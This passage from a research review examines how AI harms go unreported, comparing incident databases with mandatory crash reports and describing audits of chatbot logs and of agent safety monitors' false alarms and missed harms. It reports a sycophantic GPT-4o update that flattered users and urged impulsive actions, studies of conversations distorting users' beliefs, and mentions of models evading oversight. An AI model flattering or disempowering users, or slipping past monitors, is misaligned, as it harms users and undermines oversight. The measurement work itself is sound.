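Self-driving cars allow a proper test of the AI Incident Database, because California requires companies to report every collision within ten days and penalizes those that don't. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the database month by month. They say the two overlap for 85 months, but the dates they give, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74.

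| | AI Incident Database | California collision reports |
|---|---|---|
| Most events in one month | 4 | 22 |
| Months classed as having no incidents | 54% | 0% |
| Detected shifts in the level | 3 | 5 |

The correlation between the two monthly counts was 0.123. Allowing for a two-month delay in press coverage raised it only to 0.199, which was still not statistically significant. Only two shifts in level occurred in the same month in both records.

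The researchers also assigned each month to one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", based on the level and trend of incidents. The phase was the same in both records for 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was therefore (15.3 − 9.7)/(100 − 9.7) = 0.062.

The robotaxi company Cruise shows how the records can move in opposite directions. After one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, it suspended operations in October 2023, and its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. Average risk in the press record rose slightly over the next six months because coverage had spiked, though a change that small could easily be chance.

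These results are good evidence that a monthly count from the press is a poor guide to the number of collisions, but weaker evidence about why. The press series includes incidents outside California and crashes of Teslas under human supervision, while the compulsory reports include minor bumps, so some of the disagreement comes from counting different things.

Small numbers explain more of the mismatch. The database held 75 self-driving incidents over 128 months, or about 0.6 a month. Even if the rate never changed, chance would leave about 56% of months empty, and the actual share was 57%. The phase method labels every empty month "no evidenced occurrence". California had no months with that label, so more than half of the comparison could not have matched. The phases agreed in 13 of the 39 months when the database recorded an incident, which is a third, compared with about a fifth expected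 by chance.

With so few events, the correlation would be low even if every collision were equally likely to be reported. Suppose California had ten collisions a month on average, with a standard deviation of five, and the press covered a random 8% of them. The correlation between the two monthly counts would be about 0.42, or 0.27 if the standard deviation were three. The 95% interval around the observed correlation runs from about −0.09 to 0.33, so press coverage was probably uneven, but the interval is too wide to tell how uneven it was.

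A change in risk also takes a long time to detect in a record this sparse. If the rate doubled from 0.6 to 1.2 incidents a month, an analyst would need a little over three years of data on each side of the change to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

The totals are more informative than the months. California's record contained 793 collision reports. Even if all 75 incidents in the database were among them, the press record would hold at most 9.5% of the collisions, not far above the 6% typical of drug reactions. (An entry that covers several crashes could raise this slightly.)

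Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should judge the phase, using the database as one input. They used the incident reports and their knowledge of the industry to identify Waymo's arrival in California, and Cruise's entry in 2022 and exit in 2023. This is a sensible use of the reports, but the researchers already had the collision record, so it was not a blind test.

### Comparing trends, and checking company filings

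Mengesha and colleagues developed a parallel framework that relies less on absolute levels. An analyst first defines who is at risk, what exposes them, what counts as harm and over what period, then estimates harm and use separately for two periods. If both estimates of harm came from the same kind of reports, the comparison would give

(growth in recorded harm) / (growth in use) = (h₂/h₁) · (e₂/e₁)

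The reporting probability cancels if it is the same in both periods. The analyst then classifies the trend as "escalating" if use and harm per use are both growing, or "mitigating" if use is growing while harm per use falls. Under the framework, the analyst abstains when experts' plausible estimates span more than a factor of 100, which helps avoid mistaking a lack of data for a lack of harm.

Mengesha and colleagues' case study on chatbots and self-harm shows how unstable the counts are. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the 2025 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases because a few of them covered many conversations. The count therefore grew sixfold when measured in entries and at least 5,000-fold when measured in cases. News stories and lawsuits about chatbots and suicide were also drawing attention to the subject, so e probably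 changed. The researchers sensibly use the database only as a lower bound on harm.

Company filings are a limited second source, although US-listed companies must tell investors about material risks. *Whose Risks Count?* found 1,901 incidents for which a company involved had filed reports both before and after. In half of them, the company had never disclosed that type of risk, even when a general warning that AI may be inaccurate could count as disclosure. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the incidents, or 1.7%.

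The gaps in company filings depend on the type of harm. Filings covered the type of risk in 67% of system failures but in only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. The researchers suggest that companies disclose a harm when somebody can make them pay for it. If so, filings would add little information about harms with no obvious victim who could sue. The study started from incidents in the public databases, so it can't show how many incidents companies disclosed that the press missed.

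### Trying the borrowed estimators

Capture–recapture needs two lists of harms compiled independently, but the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor both depend on the press. In a hypothetical case, journalists cover 100 of 1,000 harms. One database includes 40 of these 100 and the other includes 60, with 24 in both. The estimate is 40 × 60 / 24 = 100, which matches the number journalists covered but is only a tenth of the true total. If both databases are more likely to include famous cases, the overlap will be larger and the estimate even lower.

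A third database built from news would not help, because it would also miss the other 900 harms. A list from a source outside the press, such as insurance claims, hospital records or compulsory reports, could help if it had enough detail to match individual events. California's collision reports are such a list. Matching individual crashes to database entries, instead of comparing monthly totals, would show which kinds of crash reach the press.

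Estimating the number of missing incidents from repeat reports fails for a different reason. Newspapers follow each other's stories, so ten articles may go back to one witness. The 962 incidents that Richards and colleagues studied had 4,743 articles, or about 3.9 each after the first. If these were independent reports arriving at a steady rate, an incident's chance of getting no article would be exp(−3.9), or 2%. The press would then cover 98% of harms, which is implausible given the 9.5% ceiling for collisions. To use this method, an analyst would need to count only sources that learned of the event separately.

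Publicity about one product and one harm can distort the reporting odds ratio. Five consecutive entries in Atherton's batch, numbers 1487 to 1491, link ChatGPT to killings or violent attacks. Four of those events were about a year old or older when they entered the database. Atherton says some clusters of entries, including one of previously reported chatbot harms, partly reflect what the editors were researching. An odds ratio for ChatGPT and violence would have jumped when these entries appeared, even if nothing about ChatGPT had changed.

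If editors recorded how they found each case, an analyst could leave out cases found through deliberate searches. Journalists' interest in ChatGPT would still distort the ratio. Better data could come from clinics or police forces that asked about every chatbot in every relevant case, even when nobody suspected that one was involved.

### What reporting laws will add

Mandatory reports could supply the independent list that these estimators need. Mengesha and colleagues describe the EU and California rules as of May 2026. The House Science Committee summarises H.R. 9333, the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), which members of the US House introduced in June.

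| | Who reports | What they report | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, and providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | Other systems, and many harms outside the legal definition of "serious" |
| California's SB 53 | A handful of leading AI developers | Catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control | Everyday harms, and almost all companies that deploy AI |
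| H.R. 9333 (bill) | Anyone who volunteers | Vulnerabilities, failures and other flaws | Whatever companies prefer not to report |

Researchers may not see the compulsory reports. In the EU, these reports go to different authorities, which have no mandate to combine or publish them. California's SB 53 does not require public disclosure, and New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 2027, is similarly narrow.

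H.R. 9333 would be more useful for research because it provides for a national database and common definitions. The committee's amended text lists terms to define, including "hazards", "misuse" and "adverse events". Shared definitions would make it easier to match entries across lists, but a voluntary scheme would leave the reporting probability unknown. McGregor advises governments to begin with security incidents because companies and officials are already used to sharing them. That may be the most practical start, but it would leave out most of the harms an email assistant could cause.

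Another US bill from the same month, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would require AI companies to tell the Commerce Department within seven days about dangerous incidents, such as a model trying to evade human oversight, according to PYMNTS. Australia's prime minister announced in November 2026 that a new AI regulator would require rapid incident reports, according to the OECD monitor.

A legal duty to report doesn't guarantee complete records. The American hospitals filed only a third of the reports the rules required. California's rules for self-driving cars work unusually well for measuring risk because they cover minor collisions as well as serious ones, and because companies must also report their miles. If a law required companies to report incidents but not usage, researchers still couldn't separate N from h.

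### What a constraint learner can use

PU learning needs unmarked uses as well as recorded harms, so an engineer would have to combine an incident database with the operator's own log. But news stories rarely contain the features found in a log, such as the exact sequence of actions before a deletion, and the harms that reach the news are not a random sample.

The databases are much better as a catalogue of what can go wrong. An engineer could use the case of the deleted lecture notes to write a rule that the email assistant must make a backup before it edits or deletes files. Similar cases, rewritten in the format of the log, could be the known unsafe examples that PROCO uses to test its cost functions. Reviewers could also use these cases to decide which sessions to audit first. Sorting thousands of reports by kind of harm is now feasible. *Whose Risks Count?* used an AI model whose labels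 agreed closely with a human coder's (kappa 0.92), and MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compares eight models with expert reviewers on the same kind of task.

A learner should not use the number of entries to decide how heavily to penalize a harm or how common to assume it is. Atherton's batch has 27 entries on scams and impersonation and five on pricing, hiring and other economic harms. A learner that treated these counts as rates would conclude that scams are more than five times as common as economic harms, but much of the difference may arise because scam victims notice their loss and rejected job applicants often don't.

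## Correcting logs of conversations and agent runs

Unlike an incident database, the log of a chatbot or an agent stores every interaction in full, including each message and, for an agent, each command and its result. Most entries lack only a judgment of harm, so reviewers can go back and read the unmarked conversations. If they read a random sample, they can estimate how many harms were left unmarked, without having to explain why.

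### What each kind of mark misses

| Mark | What produces it | Harms it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| User rating | A user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down | Harms that please the user or appear later |
| Complaint | A user notices a loss, blames the system and writes in | Harms that users overlook or put down to something else |
| Automatic flag | A model or a rule finds a warning sign in the text | Harms that build up slowly or leave no sign in the text |
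| Human review | A person reads the conversation, often because of another mark | Harms in conversations that nobody selected for review |

Automatic flags are often based on a single message, but OpenAI notes that signs of risk can be subtle or emerge only across several messages. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards mostly evaluate single exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time.

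Flags for rare events also include many false alarms. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The company has to accept some false flags to catch a useful share of these conversations. Human review has limits too, as clinicians agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time when they judged whether the model's responses to people in distress were desirable.

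### Ratings that pointed the wrong way

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

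Ratings and other user feedback failed again when used to test the finished model. The few users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. Three days later, OpenAI began withdrawing it. OpenAI published no rating figures and had changed several things at once, so this case does not show how much of the problem came from the ratings.

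Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Who's in Charge?*. They looked for conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, for example by confirming a delusion or scripting every message to a partner. In a random sample of about 1.5 million conversations from one week, one in 1,300 had the potential to severely distort beliefs, one in 2,100 value judgments, and one in 6,000 actions.

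They then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings fell below average when users showed signs, often expressions of regret, that they had acted against their values or adopted judgments that weren't their own. But users who had apparently come to believe something false still rated their conversations above average, so the ratings didn't reveal a harm that the users hadn't recognised.

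The corrections for missing reports assume that a mark means real harm. These ratings break that assumption, because a thumbs-down may only mean that the answer was too long. Suppose the log has 10,000 conversations with harmful flattery and 10,000 harmless ones, and users rate 5% of each. If 10% of the ratings for flattery and 20% of the ratings for harmless conversations are thumbs-down, the flattery receives 50 and the harmless conversations receive 100. A learner that treats thumbs-down as recorded harm would estimate that the flattery is half as harmful as the harmless conversations.

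Ratings can also determine which conversations remain in the log. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited period and rated ones for longer, so Sharma and colleagues had to use rated conversations to study trends. Disempowering conversations became more common in that data between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't tell how much of the increase is real. As models improve, for example, users may send fewer ratings about simple failures, which would make disempowering conversations a larger share of the rated ones.

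### A two-part audit

Suppose a log holds 1,000,000 conversations, of which an automatic monitor has flagged 2,000. Reviewers check a random sample of the flagged conversations and a separate random sample of the rest:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 2,000 | 998,000 |
| Checked | 200 | 2,000 |
| Found harmful | 150 (75%) | 6 (0.3%) |
| Estimated harms | 1,500 | 3,000 |
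| 95% interval | 1,400–1,600 | 1,100–6,500 |

The estimate is about 4,500 harms, so the flags caught a third of them. Most of the uncertainty comes from the six harms among the unflagged conversations, because each stands for 499 harms in the log. The total could plausibly be from 2,600 to 8,000, and the share that the flags caught could be from 19% to 58%.

Checking only the flagged conversations would have shown that the flags were fairly accurate but missed the other 3,000 harms. A single random sample of 2,200 conversations would have included only about four flagged ones, too few to estimate how accurate the flags were.

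*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) recommends a similar two-part design for researchers who label data with a language model. In its example, correcting the cases the model missed removed all the bias in the final result, while correcting its false positives removed none. Missed cases can be scarce even when the category is common. In this example, 13% of postings belonged to the category and the model missed 55% of those, so a random sample of 250 postings would contain only about 18 misses.

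Even if reviewers had found no harm in the random sample of 2,000 unflagged conversations, the true rate of harm among unflagged conversations could still have been as high as about 3/2,000, or 0.15%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, the flags would have missed 1,500 harms, as many as they caught. To show that the flags catch at least 90% of harms, reviewers would need to check about 18,000 unflagged conversations and find no harm.

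### Checking more where harm is likely

Reviewers can find more harms with the same effort by selecting risky conversations more often. They need to know each conversation's chance of selection, because they then weight each harm they find by one divided by that chance.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that has run daily for more than a year at Pinterest, an image-sharing site. The chance of selecting an image rises with its number of views and with a risk score from the site's safety models. A small constant added to the score gives even apparently safe images some chance of selection. The score affects only which images the system checks, so a bad score makes the estimated violation rate less precise but does not bias it. Across the site's policies,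 the measured violation rate was only weakly correlated with confirmed user reports, so report counts alone would have been a poor guide to how common violations were.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) uses the same principle to estimate how often a model's answers are correct. It groups the answers by the model's stated confidence and draws a random sample from each group. The estimate is valid even if the model is overconfident.

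Suppose the two-part audit uses a risk score that puts 50,000 of the unflagged conversations in a high-risk group, and that group contains 2,700 of the 3,000 missed harms. If reviewers check 1,000 conversations from that group and 1,000 from the rest, they will find about 54 harms in the high-risk group, compared with six in a sample drawn from all the unflagged conversations. The standard error of the estimate falls by nearly half.

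But reviewers will probably find no harm in their sample of 1,000 from the other 948,000 conversations, which could still contain about 2,800 harms. If they do find one, it counts as 948 harms. A risk score is therefore very useful for collecting examples of harm, but it can't rule out a large number of harms in conversations that look safe.

### When the reviewer makes mistakes

A language model can check far more conversations than people can. Dobi and colleagues report that using one cut their costs more than tenfold and the time needed about fifteenfold, with decisions of comparable quality. The formula that Bello and colleagues applied to animal collisions can correct for the model's mistakes, given the share of harms it recognises and the share of harmless conversations it wrongly marks. Suppose a model, instead of a person, had found the six harms among the 2,000 unflagged conversations:

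| Harms recognised | Harmless conversations wrongly marked | Estimated missed harms |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 3,000 |
| 80% | 0% | 3,700 |
| 80% | 0.1% | 2,500 |
| 80% | 0.2% | 1,250 |
| 80% | 0.3% | 0 |

When harm is rare, false positives matter more than misses. If a model misses a fifth of harms, correcting for this raises the estimate by a quarter. But if it wrongly marks three harmless conversations in a thousand as harmful, those errors could account for every conversation it flags. Dobi and colleagues therefore write their model's instructions to produce as few false positives as possible while still catching enough violations.

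Showing that the false positive rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless test conversations without a single error. Having people recheck everything the model marks, here six conversations, takes much less work. This removes the false positives if the people judge correctly, but it does not recover the harms the model missed.

The error rates also have to come from similar conversations. Dobi and colleagues warn that risky content may be harder to judge, so a convenient test set can give the wrong rates. They measure the errors on items drawn in the same way as the main sample. These rates are estimates, so the final interval should include their uncertainty. *AuAu* (2026), a test for authoritarian attitudes in language models, does this by resampling both the answers and the human-labelled examples used to measure the judge's errors.

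Sharma and colleagues' study shows how hard it is to meet these conditions. A weaker model screened all 1,499,397 conversations and passed 110,233 to a stronger model for a full rating. To test this screening, the researchers ran both models on 5,000 rated conversations. The weaker model discarded 11.7% of those that the stronger model classed as moderately or severely disempowering. If it discarded the same share in the main study, the true rates would be about 13% higher than the published ones. But the weaker model discarded 78% of the test conversations and 93% of those in the main study, so the samples clearly differed and the 11.7% may not apply to the main study.

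False positives could matter more. About 1,100 of the 110,233 conversations were rated severe for distortion of beliefs. If the stronger model had wrongly given that rating to 0.5% of the conversations it read, about half of the 1,100 would be false. A human labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, and the model gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. This agreement is reasonable, but 50 conversations are too few to rule out a false positive rate of 0.5%. The researchers warn against treating their figures as precise.

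### Ranking the alarms of agent monitors

Safety monitors for agents read a run's commands and results and raise an alarm if something looks dangerous. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 39.4% to 57.9% of the alarms were false across four combinations of monitor and benchmark. In a real log, where nearly all runs may be safe, the share could be higher.

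They used PU learning, with "safe" as the positive class, to rank the alarms so that reviewers would see the likely false ones first. For each combination, the method had 40 runs known to be safe and a set of unlabelled alarms. The monitor had passed all 40 runs, whereas a false alarm is a safe run that it rejected, so the known examples do not represent the cases reviewers want to find. A program that only learns to recognise runs like the 40 will learn to imitate the monitor, including its mistakes.

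The new method tries to bridge this gap in four steps:

1. Train a classifier to tell the known-safe runs from the alarms. Its boundary shows roughly where the monitor starts to object.
2. Shift the numerical description of each known-safe run to that boundary, as if the monitor had almost flagged it. Examples that need a large shift keep more of their original score.
3. Train a model to rank these examples above the alarms, with a smaller penalty for ranking an alarm highly if it looks safe.
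4. Train three such models from different random starts, teach a final model their median ranking, and adjust the result using groups of similar runs.

The main test had 510 alarms, of which 239 were false. A larger one had 4,054 alarms, of which 638 were false. The table shows how many false alarms each method placed at the top of the list, with averages over three training runs for the trained methods in the main test:

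| Ranking method | Main test, top 5% (27 alarms) | Main test, top 20% (104 alarms) | Larger test, top 5% (about 203 alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order (expected) | 12.6 | 48.9 | 32 |
| Monitor's own score | 12 | 50 | 34 |
| Small language model judging each run again | 18 | 50 | not tested |
| PULDA, the best existing PU method | 17 | 53.3 | 66 |
| New method | 22.7 | 65 | 94 |

The monitor's own score was no better than chance at separating false alarms from real ones, so raising its alarm threshold would not have helped. The new method was clearly the best, but in the larger test, more than half of the 5% of alarms it ranked most likely to be false were real. An operator who dismissed that 5% unread would have ignored about 109 dangerous runs. Yan and colleagues therefore use the ranking only to decide what people review first.

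Bekker and Davis's method for uneven reporting, used with a model of how the monitor selects runs, found 12 false alarms in the top 5%, no better than the monitor's score. This is unsurprising, because a false alarm had no chance of being among the known-safe runs, and weighting cannot correct for a probability of zero.

### Why missed harms are harder to find

Operators also want the reverse, a ranking of unflagged runs that puts missed harms first. Yan and colleagues did not test this. It would have the same selection problem, because the known harms would be those the monitor caught, while the hidden ones would be those it missed. Missed harms are also much rarer than false alarms. In the larger test, 16% of all alarms were false, compared with 46% of the top 5% as ranked by the method, nearly three times the share. In the two-part audit, a ranking that tripled the share of harms among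 the top unflagged conversations would raise it from 0.3% to 0.9%, so reviewers would still have to read about 110 conversations to find one harm.

Reviewers also have less evidence of missed harms. They can often check an alarm by reading the commands that caused it, but a missed harm may have left no trace in the log, as when the email assistant deletes a file that the user needed. In conversations, Sharma and colleagues could identify some actual harm from statements such as "it wasn't me", written after a user had sent a message that Claude drafted. They found signs of distorted actions in 0.018% of conversations and signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048%. The researchers think these figures are probably lower bounds, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

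### From the audit to a constraint

An audit can estimate e, the reporting probability that the earlier corrections require. The two-part audit gives 1,500/4,500, or about 33%. Since only 75% of the flags were correct, each new flag counts as 0.75/(1/3), or about 2.25 harms. A reporting model repeats this calculation for different kinds of conversation, but six missed harms are too few to estimate separate probabilities for more than one or two kinds. With a risk score, reviewers would find 54 missed harms, which would allow a more detailed model, though mainly for harms that the score can recognise.

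Suppose the budget allows harm in 0.3% of conversations. Counting only the flags gives a rate of 0.2%, which is within budget. The estimate from the audit is 0.45%, with a range of 0.26% to 0.8%, so the chatbot is probably over budget. A cautious learner would use 0.8% until reviewers had checked more conversations.

These rates describe the policy that produced the log, and a newly trained policy may behave differently, so it makes sense to direct some of the next checks at the actions the new policy favours. *Which Rewards Matter?* (Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) studies a similar choice, in which a learner can find out the reward in only a few situations. The most useful labels were those along the best route and those that helped the learner recover after leaving it. Choosing situations at random worked surprisingly well in some tasks, because rare situations can matter a lot.

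Their learner fills in unknown rewards with zero or the lowest possible value, but a learner of safety constraints should keep a cautious estimate of the harm from unchecked actions. Some checks should remain random, both to find unexpected harms and because certifying the training data depends on randomly sampled judgments. The operator has to repeat the audit whenever the monitor or the policy changes.

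Privacy limits the most important part of the audit, which is reading a random sample of conversations. Users who rate a conversation on Claude.ai share its text with Anthropic, but users who leave no rating have not agreed to that. Sharma and colleagues therefore had models read the random sample and write summaries without personal details. They tested the models' accuracy on rated conversations but not on ordinary ones. An operator could ask a random sample of users for permission, but harmed users might be more or less likely to agree. Outside researchers face the same restriction. In a pilot programme, Anthropic let three institutions study Claude's use through its privacy-preserving tool and carried out a further privacy audit of the data it shared.

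Reading conversations is also slow. At five minutes each, the 2,200 checks in the two-part audit would take about 180 hours, and the 18,000 clean checks needed to show that the flags catch 90% of harms would take 1,500 hours. A model can do most of the reading if people recheck everything it marks and a random sample of the conversations it passes. That sample also has to be large if harm is rare among them.
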